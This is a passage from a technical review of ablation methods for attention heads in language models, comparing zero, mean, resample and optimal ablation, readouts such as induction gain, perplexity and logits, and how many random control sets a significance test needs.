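| Optimal | $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}\,[L(M_h(X,a),\, M(X))]$ | The head may never produce this value, although it disturbs the model least |

All four remove everything that the head computed from the current input. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this total ablation and define it as replacing the head's output with a value that is statistically independent of the input. By this definition, noising with a matched counterfactual prompt is a partial ablation, because the counterfactual shares most of its tokens with the original prompt and the head's output on it can still carry information about the original.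 Adding random noise to a head's output is also partial, because the original output is still part of the sum.

Zero and mean ablation differ only in a constant, $W_O^h \bar z_h$, which the head still writes at every position after mean ablation but not after zero ablation. Later layers rely on this constant, which Wang calls a standing bias, so removing it can hurt performance even if the head's response to the input was irrelevant.

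If every text opens with the same start token, a head that always attends to the first token writes the same vector everywhere, because the first position can attend only to itself and so has the same value vector in every text. Mean ablation of such a head would change nothing, while zero ablation would delete a constant that later layers may depend on. L0H31, one of the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, attends overwhelmingly to the start token. Zeroing it lowered scores by 47.0 points in programming and 13.2 on the general benchmarks. Some of this damage may come from the missing constant, and mean ablation would show how much.

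Li and Janson introduced optimal ablation to find the least damage that removing a component's information can do. The loss $L$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ablated model's prediction and the intact model's prediction, whether or not the intact model was correct. This divergence is zero when the two probability distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. No formula gives the constant $a^*$ directly, so they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. For attention heads, they optimize the constant at the summary, before the output matrix, so that it can only write in directions available to the head.

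A short argument shows that no other total ablation can do less damage. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the constant $a$ replaces the summary. A total ablation that draws its replacement $A$ at random causes the damage

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\,[g(A)] \;\ge\; \min_a g(a) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}$$

The first step holds because $A$ is independent of the input, and the second because an average cannot be lower than the minimum. The optimal constant is also independent of the input, so any damage beyond $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ must come from the choice of replacement.

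### Missing information and false information

Li and Janson attribute the damage from an ablation to two effects, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts false information, which either makes the model process the input as if it were a different one or conflicts with information from other components.

They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two inputs, each with its own label, and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is missing, the best the classifier can do is give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 nats. If it receives the component's value for the other input, it is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite. For a classifier that is normally 99% sure, the divergence from its normal output is 0.64 nats when the information is missing and 4.50 nats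 when the value is wrong. Resample ablation would insert the wrong value half the time, for an average divergence of 2.25 nats, most of which is due to spoofing.

Mean ablation can also do damage of its own. Suppose a head outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest, so that its average is 0. In one model, a later component squares this number. In another, it multiplies the number by a second head's output, which always has the same value. The intact result is 1 in both models. The average squared errors after ablation are:

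| Ablation | Later component squares the output | Later component multiplies it by a matching output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 0 | 2 |
| Optimal | 0 | 1 |

In the first model the sign never mattered, so removing it should do no damage. Mean ablation does damage because it gives the later component a 0, which the head never produces. In the second model the sign does matter, and the smallest possible error for a replacement independent of the input is 1. Resampling doubles this error because the resampled sign disagrees with the second head's half the time. So neither method is always more accurate. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant under squared error if the rest of the model responds linearly to the head, but language models are generally far from linear.

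The components of a network are so closely related that changing almost any one of them puts the model out of distribution, meaning in a state that never occurred in training. Li and Janson therefore consider this too broad an objection to zero ablation, although critics often raise it. The unusual state matters if it changes later computation in a way that missing information would not.

A model could also learn during training to treat zero as a sign that a component is missing. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, has this effect. It makes zero ablation more accurate, but it also favors spreading the same function over many components, which makes localization harder.

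Optimal ablation has limits too. If a head always sends a strong and exact signal, there may be no neutral value, and every constant will spoof to some extent. The optimization may also find a constant that activates a mechanism the model does not normally use for the task, so that the measured damage is low even though the intact model relies on the head. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for sufficiently complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms.

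### Which text the average comes from

Mean ablation requires a reference text. Wang runs the intact model on $N$ prompts of $T$ tokens each and averages the head's summary over all of them:

$$\bar z_h = \frac{z_h^{(1)}(1) + z_h^{(1)}(2) + \dots + z_h^{(N)}(T)}{N\,T}$$

Here $z_h^{(n)}(t)$ is the summary at position $t$ of prompt $n$. Wang uses repeated blocks of random tokens as the reference when measuring copying, and a sample of the Pile, a large collection of text, when measuring natural-text loss, so the constant is the head's average on the kind of text being tested. An average from ordinary prose could be quite abnormal for random tokens.

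Matching the reference to the task also has a disadvantage, because the average preserves whatever the prompts have in common. For example, every prompt for indirect object identification calls for a name. If a head signals only that a name should come next, its output is the same on every prompt, and mean ablation over those prompts leaves it unchanged. An average over general text would largely remove this signal. Both choices are valid, but the task average tests whether the head distinguishes between prompts of one task, while the general average tests whether it contributes to the task at all.

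Researchers also have to decide whether to use a single average over all positions or a separate average for each. Separate averages would preserve information about position, which is a problem for copying. In Wang's prompts each block has 128 tokens, so the earlier occurrence of a token is always exactly 128 positions back. One of the copying routes in GPT-2 uses a head that copies the position of the earlier occurrence. At any given place in the prompt, this head would write much the same positional signal every time. Separate averages would keep that signal, so the ablation could miss a head that copying depends on. Wang's single average removes the signal, along with positional information unrelated to copying, so it is the stricter choice.

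### Where the choice changed the verdict

Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, removing each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs in turn. They also used counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with random other names. For the median component, the middle column below gives the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each method.

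| Ablation | Optimal damage as a share of this method's damage | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, about 89% of the damage from zeroing and 67% of the damage from mean ablation was avoidable without giving the model any information about the input. These are medians over all components, many of which probably matter little for this task, so they do not measure how much each method exaggerates the importance of a strong head.

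The rank correlations are more relevant to localization, since a uniform exaggeration would not change the order of the heads. Zero ablation agreed least with the counterfactual ranking, so it can also change which heads seem most important. However, counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard because it is only partial and can also spoof. The choice of method also affects faithfulness scores, which require ablating everything outside a circuit.

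In Liu's study, the measured importance of one head depended on how it was removed. Liu gave small models worked solutions to GSM8K problems and had them state the final answer, which they did largely by copying the last number in the solution. In Gemma-2-2B, zeroing head L14H4 lowered accuracy by 19.4 percentage points from a baseline of 69.7%, the largest drop for any single head. Replacing the head's output with its mean lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points.

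The two ablated models differ only in the constant that L14H4 writes, so the gap of about 19 points must come from that constant. Gemma needs the head's average output but not its variation from problem to problem. L14H4 is therefore not indispensable for carrying the particular number to the answer. It could still help signal that the model should copy a number at all, because an average over similar prompts would preserve that signal.

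Liu's zero and mean ablations gave closer results for larger sets of heads. Mean ablation of the top 20 heads lowered Gemma's accuracy by 52 points and Qwen's by 33.5. Accuracy in both models therefore depends on more than these heads' average outputs, although Qwen's drop was only 43% of the drop from zeroing. The two methods differed more on Llama, where zeroing just five heads lowered accuracy by 20 points but mean ablation never lowered it by more than 6.5.

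Zero and mean ablation had similar effects on the five mathematics heads that Bair and colleagues located in Llama-3.1-8B. The drops on GSM8K were similar, and accuracy on simple arithmetic fell by 60.2 points with zero ablation and 55.4 with mean ablation. These differences are within the variation between repeated runs. The average of the general benchmarks fell by 1.0 point with either method. Most of the damage must therefore come from losing what the heads compute from each problem. But the comparison covers the five heads as a set, so it does not show that the two methods would agree on each head separately.

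Huang used only zero ablation and names this as a limitation. Zero ablation also removes a head's average output, which in the first two layers can disturb nearly all later computation. Four of the five heads Huang selected are in those layers, so it is unclear how much of the effect of ablating them comes from losing the information they carry.

### Criteria for an ablation method

An ablation should remove only the component being tested. Whether it does depends mainly on where researchers intervene, and they can check by comparing the values entering the output matrix before and after the intervention. At the ablated layer, only the target head's entries should differ, although heads in later layers will respond to the change. Replacing keys or values that several query heads share fails this test if the claim concerns only one of those heads.

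The ablation should also remove all of the head's input-dependent signal. For zero, mean and optimal ablation, researchers can check that the replacement is identical on different prompts and, if position could carry the signal, at different positions. For resample ablation, they need to choose the other input independently of the current one. Counterfactual ablation deliberately keeps the signal that the two prompts share, so it can support claims about the information that differs between them, such as which names occur, but it cannot show that the model doesn't need the head at all.

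Finally, the ablation should add little damage of its own. This criterion makes sense only together with the previous one, because a method that removes nothing would meet it perfectly. Among total ablations, optimal ablation adds the least damage by definition, and the gap between its damage and another method's measures what the other method adds. But the best constant for one head depends on which other heads are missing, so researchers have to repeat the optimization for every set. This may be feasible for one list of candidates, but it takes a lot of compute with many control sets, which need the same optimization for a fair comparison.

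Mean ablation is a reasonable default because one pass over the reference text provides the constants for every head and every set of heads. Its results are more convincing if a second method gives similar ones. If zeroing a head does much more damage than mean ablation, as it did for L14H4, the evidence supports a claim about the head's average output, not about the information it moves.

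## Measuring the damage: copying, perplexity and factual recall

A readout is a quantity that researchers measure before and after an ablation. To test a claim about copying heads, they need one readout for copying and others for abilities that the ablation should not affect, usually predicting ordinary text and recalling facts. Each readout can also change for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure.

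### Copying: the induction gain

Wang measures copying with prompts in which there is nothing else to predict. Each prompt consists of a start token, a block of 128 random tokens and an exact copy of that block. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second:

$$G = \bar L_1 - \bar L_2$$

Over 32 such prompts, the intact GPT-2 small has a loss of 12.61 nats on the first block and 0.21 on the second, so its gain is 12.40 nats. The first-block loss is higher than the 10.8 nats of a uniform guess because the model was trained on ordinary text and gives most random tokens less probability than chance. The second-block loss corresponds to a typical probability of 0.81 for the correct token. The first token of the second block is as hard to predict as the ones before it, because nothing in the prompt shows that a repeat is about to start. This token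 adds 12.6/128, or about 0.1 nats, to the average, which is probably half of the second block's loss.

Wang reports an ablation's effect as the share of the gain that it destroys, $1 - G_{\text{ablated}}/G_{\text{clean}}$. The gain is the difference between the first-block and second-block losses, so it can shrink if the second-block loss rises or the first-block loss falls, but only a rise in the second-block loss indicates worse copying. The first-block loss could fall if the ablation made the model less confident in its usual predictions. No model can achieve an average loss below 10.8 nats on random tokens, so this fall can account for at most 1.8 nats, or about 14% of GPT-2 small's gain.

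The first-block loss can rise much further than it can fall. In a separate experiment, Wang left all the heads in place and deleted two directions from the residual stream at every layer, choosing the directions in several ways. Three of the results show why both losses matter (in nats):

| Model and deleted directions | First block | Second block | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, intact | 12.56 | 0.25 | 12.31 |
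| GPT-2 small, two directions that carry position | 12.84 | 11.89 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 small, two directions with the most variation on ordinary text | 18.40 | 16.84 | 1.56 |
| GPT-2 large, intact | 12.54 | 0.26 | 12.28 |
| GPT-2 large, two coordinates with the largest values | 15.08 | 0.46 | 14.62 |

Both deletions in GPT-2 small remove about 90% of the gain. Deleting the positional directions leaves the first-block loss almost unchanged, so the model has mainly lost the benefit of the repeat. The other deletion also adds almost 6 nats to the first-block loss, so the model now predicts everything worse. In GPT-2 large, the gain increases by 19%, although the second-block loss is slightly worse. Reporting only the gain would make it look as if this deletion had improved copying.

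Olsson and colleagues met the same problem with ordinary text. Their in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. Once a model has formed induction heads, the later token's loss is about 0.4 nats lower. When they removed heads other than induction heads from small models without MLPs, this gap usually grew, as if the damage had made the models better at using context.

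Their explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from its general knowledge of language or from the context. Suppose an ablation damages the general knowledge. At the 50th token there is little context to copy from, so the loss might rise from 4.0 to 4.6 nats. At the 500th token the model can often copy instead, so the loss might rise only from 3.6 to 4.0. Both predictions are worse, but the later token's advantage has grown from 0.4 to 0.6. The score is also a poor guide to overall ability. It was about the same for small models and for one with 13 billion parameters, although the large models predicted better at every position.

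Other copying prompts have no first block to use as a baseline. Huang records only the log-probability of the fourth word in the short list described earlier, so a decrease could reflect either worse copying or general damage. Distinguishing between them requires another task, and Huang used arithmetic.

The length of the repeat also affects how well models copy. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, placed a single random pair of tokens, A and B, in a sequence of 256 tokens and ended the sequence with A. The intact Pythia 1B predicted B in only 4.05% of cases and OLMo 1B in 1.00%. One repeated token is weak evidence that the next will repeat too, whereas each token of the second block in Wang's prompts adds more evidence. Heads that matter for one test may therefore matter less for the other.

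### Perplexity and what an average conceals

For ordinary text, the usual readout is the average loss over all tokens or its exponential, perplexity. If an ablation adds $\Delta L$ nats to the loss, then

$$\frac{\text{perplexity after}}{\text{perplexity before}} = e^{\Delta L}$$

Adding 0.05 nats to the loss raises perplexity by 5%, adding 0.5 nats raises it by 65%, and adding 1 nat multiplies it by 2.7, whatever the starting perplexity.

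A model can lose a skill even if its perplexity rises only slightly. If 1% of tokens depend on a skill and the loss on each rises by 3 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.03 nats and perplexity by 3%, even though the probability of each of those tokens falls to about a twentieth of what it was. Olsson and colleagues note that even the emergence of arithmetic during training would barely be visible in the overall loss. The loss of such a skill is even harder to detect in a small sample. Wang's sample of the Pile has 8,192 tokens (32 sequences of 256), so a skill needed for one token in a thousand would come up about eight times.

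Perplexity depends partly on copying, because ordinary text repeats names, phrases and technical terms. Removing copying heads should therefore raise perplexity even if those heads only copy. In the *Harry Potter* passage that Olsson and colleagues examined, most of the predictions that changed as induction heads formed were at tokens that occur several times. If perplexity rises after an ablation, the heads may have other functions, or the text may contain many repeats.

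Splitting the loss helps to distinguish these explanations. Let $r$ be the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same text. The total change is then

$$\Delta L = r\,\Delta L_{\text{repeated}} + (1-r)\,\Delta L_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.4 and an ablation adds 0.50 nats on repeated tokens but only 0.02 on new ones. The average rises by 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.21 nats. Another ablation could add 0.21 nats to every token and have the same effect on perplexity, but a loss of copying would produce the first pattern, not the second.

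This split is still coarse. A word such as "the" occurs in almost every long text, and a model can often predict it from grammar alone. Because induction heads copy what followed the current token earlier in the text, a more precise split is by whether the same continuation comes next. If it does, removing the heads should raise the loss. If a different one comes next, as at the first "Mrs Potter", removing them should lower it. If the current token has not occurred before, simple induction has nothing to copy and the loss should hardly change. In an unsplit average, the increases and decreases partly cancel.

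Researchers also need to check which tokens a "natural-text" loss covers. For the prompts in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu kept only positions whose correct next token had already appeared in the text, so the loss covers only repeated tokens. It is not comparable with a loss averaged over all the tokens of a text. Xu reused natural-text prompts from that study in the later ablation tests, including the Pythia 1B test below.

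### Factual recall without the answer in the prompt

A factual-recall test needs prompts that the model can complete only from knowledge stored in its weights. A typical fill-in prompt is "The capital of France is", which does not contain the answer, "Paris". Gema and colleagues used direct questions instead. One set asked for the country of a city, and another contained 100 questions about popular subjects, such as who the mother of Jesus was. They added simple sums as a third test that requires no retrieval from the prompt. The model cannot copy the answer to Huang's arithmetic problems from the prompt, because both numbers are positive and their sum is larger than either.

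Worked examples in a prompt can reintroduce copying. A model trained only to continue text may respond to a bare question with another question, so researchers often put a few solved examples before it. If an example happens to contain the answer, the model can copy it. Even if none does, the model can use the examples to work out what kind of answer to give. Olsson and colleagues found an attention head that does something similar in a 40-layer model. They gave the model lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number encoded whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions in earlier lines of the same type. It also met their definition of an induction head when tested on repeated random tokens.

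Removing such a head could lower the score on a recall test with worked examples even if every fact is still in the weights. Researchers can check for this by rewriting the same questions as fill-in sentences without examples. They can also compare the logits of the correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as Paris and Rome. If the removal has only made the model worse at identifying the type of answer required, both cities should become less likely by about the same factor, so the gap between their logits should stay about the same.

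To compare the damage to retrieval with the damage to other abilities, Gema and colleagues define a dissociation score:

$$DS = \frac{R_0 - R}{R_0} - \frac{P_0 - P}{P_0}$$

$R$ is the score on questions whose answers depend on the prompt, $P$ is the average accuracy on the two factual sets and the sums, and the subscript 0 marks the intact model. The dissociation score is 1 if retrieval from the prompt disappears and the other abilities are intact. But $P$ can hide the loss of one of those abilities. If all three accuracies start at 90% and one falls to zero, $P$ drops by only a third and the dissociation score can still be as high as 0.67, so the separate accuracies are more informative. Questions about popular subjects may also be too easy a test, since a model probably stores the best-known facts most robustly.

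### Accuracy, log-probability and logits

For any of these tasks, researchers can record whether the model's top choice is correct, the log-probability of the correct token, its raw logit, or the difference between its logit and that of a chosen wrong answer. The log-probability of token $y$ is

$$\log p_y = z_y - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

where $z_y$ is its logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The second term is the softmax normalizer, which makes the probabilities add up to one. If every logit falls by 3, the normalizer also falls by 3 and no probability changes.

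A made-up example with a three-token vocabulary shows how the readouts differ. The initial logits are 3 for "Paris" (the correct answer), 1 for "Rome" (the comparison answer) and 2 for "the".

| Change | Top choice correct? | Log-probability of "Paris" | Logit of "Paris" | "Paris" minus "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | −0.41 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| All logits fall by 3 | yes | −0.41 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
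| "Paris" falls by 0.5 | yes | −0.60 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| "the" rises by 3 | no | −2.14 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The correct answer's raw logit can fall sharply without any change in the prediction, if all logits fall equally, and it can stay the same when "the" becomes more likely than the correct answer. The logit difference is unaffected by shifts common to all logits, but it doesn't measure changes in tokens outside the chosen pair. Accuracy changes only when the top prediction does.

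Huang's experiments show that accuracy can be uninformative at either end of its range. GPT-2 small solved none of 200 arithmetic problems, so no ablation could lower its score (a floor effect). It completed 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly, close to the ceiling, although the typical probability of the correct word was only 0.44. An ablation that lowered this probability to 0.26 would reduce its log-probability by about half a nat, but might still leave the correct word ranked first in nearly every prompt. Huang therefore selected and tested heads by log-probability.

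Log-probability can still change when accuracy is at the floor, but the change is hard to interpret. For arithmetic, it averages −7.44 nats, which means the model gives the correct sum a probability of about 1 in 1,700 and has little arithmetic ability to lose. A change could reflect how readily the model produces numbers at all. Huang's bootstrap confidence interval for the accuracy runs from 0.0% to 0.0% because resampling 200 failures can produce only failures, but a true accuracy of up to about 1.5% would be compatible with the same result. A good comparison task is one that the intact model performs well but not perfectly.

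### When the logit falls and the loss does not

Xu zeroed nine candidate heads in the first four layers of Pythia 1B and measured the model's predictions on 2,000 natural-text prompts. The raw logit and the loss gave very different results. The loss is the normalizer minus the correct token's logit, so the average normalizer in the last row is the sum of the average loss and the average logit.

| Readout | Intact | Heads removed | Change |
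|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct token | 12.19 | 9.19 | −3.00 |
| Loss | 5.955 | 6.005 | +0.050 |
| Accuracy | 27.9% | 21.1% | −6.8 points |
| Normalizer | 18.15 | 15.20 | −2.95 |

The logit fell by 52.5 standard deviations more than the average for five random sets of nine heads, while the loss rose by only 1.95 standard deviations more. Even that difference in loss is largely because removing the random sets lowered the loss, by 0.236 nats on average.

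Xu attributes the gap to downstream redundancy, arguing that the nine heads matter for the correct token but that later layers partly rebuild their contribution, which limits the rise in loss. On this view, the logit is a better indicator than the loss of what the heads do. Xu also describes the drop in the logit as a drop in log-probability, but the average log-probability is the negative of the loss. It fell by only 0.05 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 5%.

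A more basic problem with the redundancy explanation is that the model computes its logits after the last layer, so both the logit and the loss already include any rebuilding by later layers. The two differ only by the normalizer, which fell by 2.95. The gap between them shows that the logits of competing tokens also fell, but not which layers were responsible.

A shift common to all logits would explain most of the gap without any rebuilding. If the vectors that convert the final residual stream into logits share a component, a change along that component raises or lowers every logit together. Removing heads in the first four layers could easily cause such a change, because the output of those heads feeds into all later layers.

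The common shift in the logits cannot explain everything, because it would leave the order of the tokens, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged. The model lost about a quarter of its correct top choices, so some logits must have moved relative to others. Perhaps the ablation also made the model less confident overall, which would raise the loss where it had been right and lower it where it had been confidently wrong. A large common shift together with these relative changes would fit all the figures in the table.

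Xu recommends relying mainly on the target logit, then on accuracy, and treating loss as a conservative check. The Pythia result is a reason to give the raw logit less weight, because most of the logit's fall had no effect on the correct token's probability. Subtracting the average logit of the whole vocabulary, as Olsson and colleagues do when they attribute logits to heads, would remove the common shift. If the correct token's logit still fell by about 3, a common shift could not be the cause. To test for redundancy, researchers would have to compare what the later layers write in the intact and ablated runs and see whether that output favours the correct token more strongly once the nine heads are ablated.

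## Comparing with control heads

Removing almost any set of heads changes a model's readouts, so the damage from removing candidate heads means little on its own. Researchers therefore repeat the ablation with a control set, usually heads chosen at random, and compare the damage. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates the need for such comparisons with a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper warns that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Xu tested ablation on a network with nearly random weights, Pythia 1B after its first training step. Removing the heads that would later attend to the first token had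 no clear effect compared with removing random heads.

Each control can rule out a different explanation of the damage:

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random heads, same number | Removing any heads in that number does as much damage |
| Random heads from the same layers | Heads in those layers matter more, whatever they do |
| Same number of heads, all from outside the candidate set | The comparison is distorted because control sets contain candidates |
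| An unrelated task | The heads matter for every ability |
| Examples not used for selection | The heads looked important only on the prompts used to choose them |

### Choosing a fair comparison

Control heads need to come from the same layers as the heads being tested, because the output of early heads feeds into all later layers. In Pythia-160m, Wang compared a group of 25 heads with random sets of 25. Ablating sets drawn from anywhere outside the group removed a median of 6.9% of the induction gain, while ablating sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the group removed 27.4%. Some of the damage from ablating the group itself could therefore be due to which layers its heads are in.

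If the candidates include MLPs, the control set needs the same number of them. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLPs are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of the circuits that Li and Subramani extracted. A control set drawn without regard to component type would consist almost entirely of heads, so ablating the circuit might do more damage than ablating the control set just because the circuit contains more MLPs.

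Excluding the candidate heads from the control sets prevents overlap between the two groups, but excluding too many other heads makes the test easier to pass. Bajaj and colleagues took their random heads from outside the top 300 by induction score. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so this leaves the lower 70%. If ablating the top heads does more damage than ablating these, induction scores carry some information about importance. The comparison can't show that the top heads matter more than those ranked just below them.

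Random controls also fail to rule out that an effect comes from a second property that tends to accompany the one used to choose the heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave twelve models ten worked examples of a task and then a new question. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did. But these heads also tended to score highly as function-vector heads, whose average output on a task can push a model towards the right answer even when the examples in the prompt have shuffled answers.

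In seven of the twelve models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. However, Yin and Steinhardt ablated up to 20% of all heads, and the overlap grew as the lists got longer. They repeated the induction-head ablation while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads intact. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The original comparison with random heads was correct, but it did not show that induction was the reason accuracy fell.

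An unrelated task can serve as a control in two ways. Huang removed the same heads and measured a different ability. Li and Subramani kept the task the same and removed the circuits of other tasks. Their specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

where $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit of task $B$, and $n$ is the number of tasks. Every term measures accuracy on the same task, so the gap does not depend on comparing damage to a strong ability with damage to a weak one.

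As described earlier, this gap was small for circuits of heads and MLPs. Li and Subramani then removed only the components in one task's circuit that were not in another's. For most tasks, this harmed the other tasks about as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25%.

Testing heads on held-out tasks is more demanding than testing them on held-out examples of the same tasks. Yin and Steinhardt identified function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measured the damage from ablation on 19 others, so the heads could not score well merely because they suited the tasks used to find them.

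### Huang's test of five heads

Huang combined most of these controls in one experiment. On the copying prompts not used for selection, removing one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average, which reduces its probability by about a third. Huang compared the selected heads with 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 layer-matched sets. Huang repeated the procedure on DistilGPT2, which has 72 heads, and again selected five.

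| Result, in nats | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to copying, selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Damage to copying, random sets | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Damage to copying, layer-matched sets | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |
| Specificity, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Specificity, random sets | 0.011 (−0.130 to 0.163) | 0.023 (−0.159 to 0.222) |

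The figures for control sets are averages, with the range of the middle 90% in brackets. In both models, none of the 1,000 random or 1,000 layer-matched sets did as much damage to copying as the selected heads. This gives a p-value of 0.001, the probability of such an extreme result if the selected heads were no different from the controls.

In DistilGPT2, the random sets did more damage on average than the layer-matched ones because Huang allowed random sets to include the selected heads but kept these heads out of the layer-matched sets. In each model, the five selected heads account for about half of the average damage from random sets. Without them, the random average in DistilGPT2 would be about 0.042 nats, slightly below the layer-matched average, as expected if the selected layers are more important.

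Huang removed the five heads one at a time, never together, and the 0.412 nats is the average of the five effects. Each control figure is also an average of single-head effects that Huang had already measured, so 1,000 control sets required almost no extra computation. But the result applies only to the heads taken one at a time. The experiment would understate their importance if two of them can replace each other, and adding up their separate effects would overstate it if they all contribute to the same disturbance.

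The evidence for specificity in GPT-2 is much weaker. Specificity is the damage to copying minus the damage to arithmetic. Removing a selected head did 0.273 nats of damage to arithmetic, two thirds of the damage it did to copying, so specificity was 0.139 nats. Of the 1,000 random sets, 77 had a specificity at least as high, giving a p-value of 0.078. In the larger run with 500 prompts, removing the selected heads still damaged copying more than removing any control set, but specificity fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. Huang concludes that the five heads matter for copying but that the evidence does not show they are specific to it.

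In DistilGPT2, the same test succeeded with a p-value of 0.001. Removing a selected head worsened arithmetic by only 0.094 nats, about a sixth as much as it worsened copying. But DistilGPT2 also solves none of the arithmetic problems, so the floor effect described earlier applies. Huang also compared the selected heads' specificity only with that of random sets, although three of the five selected heads are in the first layer. A layer-matched comparison would show whether other heads in those layers also affect copying more than arithmetic.

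### How many control sets a test needs

The number of control sets limits how strong the evidence can be. Suppose a researcher draws $k$ control sets and $b$ of them do at least as much damage as the candidates. If the candidates are no different from the controls, they are equally likely to take any of the $k+1$ places in the ranking. The p-value is therefore

$$p = \frac{b+1}{k+1}$$

Even if no control matches the candidates, $p$ cannot be lower than $1/(k+1)$:

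| Control sets | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
| 250 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |

With five control sets, a set of heads that is no more important than the controls will beat all of them one time in six. Reporting "0 of 5" as a probability of zero hides this. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) describes the same mistake in genetics, where researchers often divide the number of random comparisons that match or beat the real result by the total number of comparisons. If they test 30,000 genes with 1,000 random comparisons each, about 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero even if none has any effect. No correction for multiple tests can remove these false findings, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero.

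Testing several head sets requires more controls. The Holm correction, a standard method, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With $m$ tests and a threshold of 0.05, a researcher needs at least $m/0.05 - 1$ control sets for any result to pass. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested twelve head sets in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, so they needed at least 239 control sets. They drew 20 for most of the head sets and 250 for the two strongest, which passed with a corrected p-value of 0.048. With 20 controls, the lowest possible corrected value would have been 0.57. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which removes directions from a model's internal state instead of heads, uses 500 random controls for eight tests, so its corrected values can be as low as 0.016.

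A single control set is especially unreliable if random sets vary widely. In one test, Kadir and Sonntag forced 100 heads to attend to one part of an image and measured how much this moved the model towards the answer shown there. The twelve candidate sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17, while individual layer-matched random sets scored between −0.34 and 0.84. The same candidates could have looked unusually effective or ineffective, depending on which random set a researcher drew. Kadir and Sonntag point out that two earlier studies of such heads relied on a single draw.

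Kadir and Sonntag also tested necessity by preventing the heads from attending to the image. The 250 random sets scored close to zero, and the two strongest head sets scored 0.116 and 0.126. But a control set that does almost no damage is a weak test of specificity, because any harmful intervention would stand out against it. They therefore tried sets they expected to cause general damage, including whole layers and random sets of 200 or 400 heads. None scored above 0.025. This is better evidence that the effect depends on which heads they removed, since removing far more heads did not reproduce it.

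### Xu's protocol

Xu's ablation test compares the candidates with five control sets on three readouts:

1. Run the intact model on 2,000 prompts and record the loss, the accuracy and the logit of the correct token.
2. Set the outputs of the candidate heads to zero and record how each readout changes.
3. Do the same for five random sets of the same size, none of which contains a candidate.
4. Subtract the average control change from the candidates' change and divide by the standard deviation of the five control changes.

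The candidates pass if the loss rises, the accuracy and logit fall, and at least one of the three changes is more than about 1.8 standard deviations from the control average. Xu also requires that at most one of the five controls raise the loss as much as the candidates do. This condition is lenient because one such control gives a p-value of 0.33.

The table below gives the loss results, except those from the natural-text test on Pythia 1B described above. The control column gives the average change and its standard deviation.

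| Model and prompts | Heads | Intact loss | Change, candidates | Change, controls | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | 9.47 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.83 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | 9.92 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | 2.05 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | 6.03 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 36.4 |
| OLMoE, one group of natural texts | 22 | 4.20 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −5.64 |
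| OLMoE, all other natural texts | 22 | 7.65 | −1.25 | −0.20 ± 0.07 | −12.94 |

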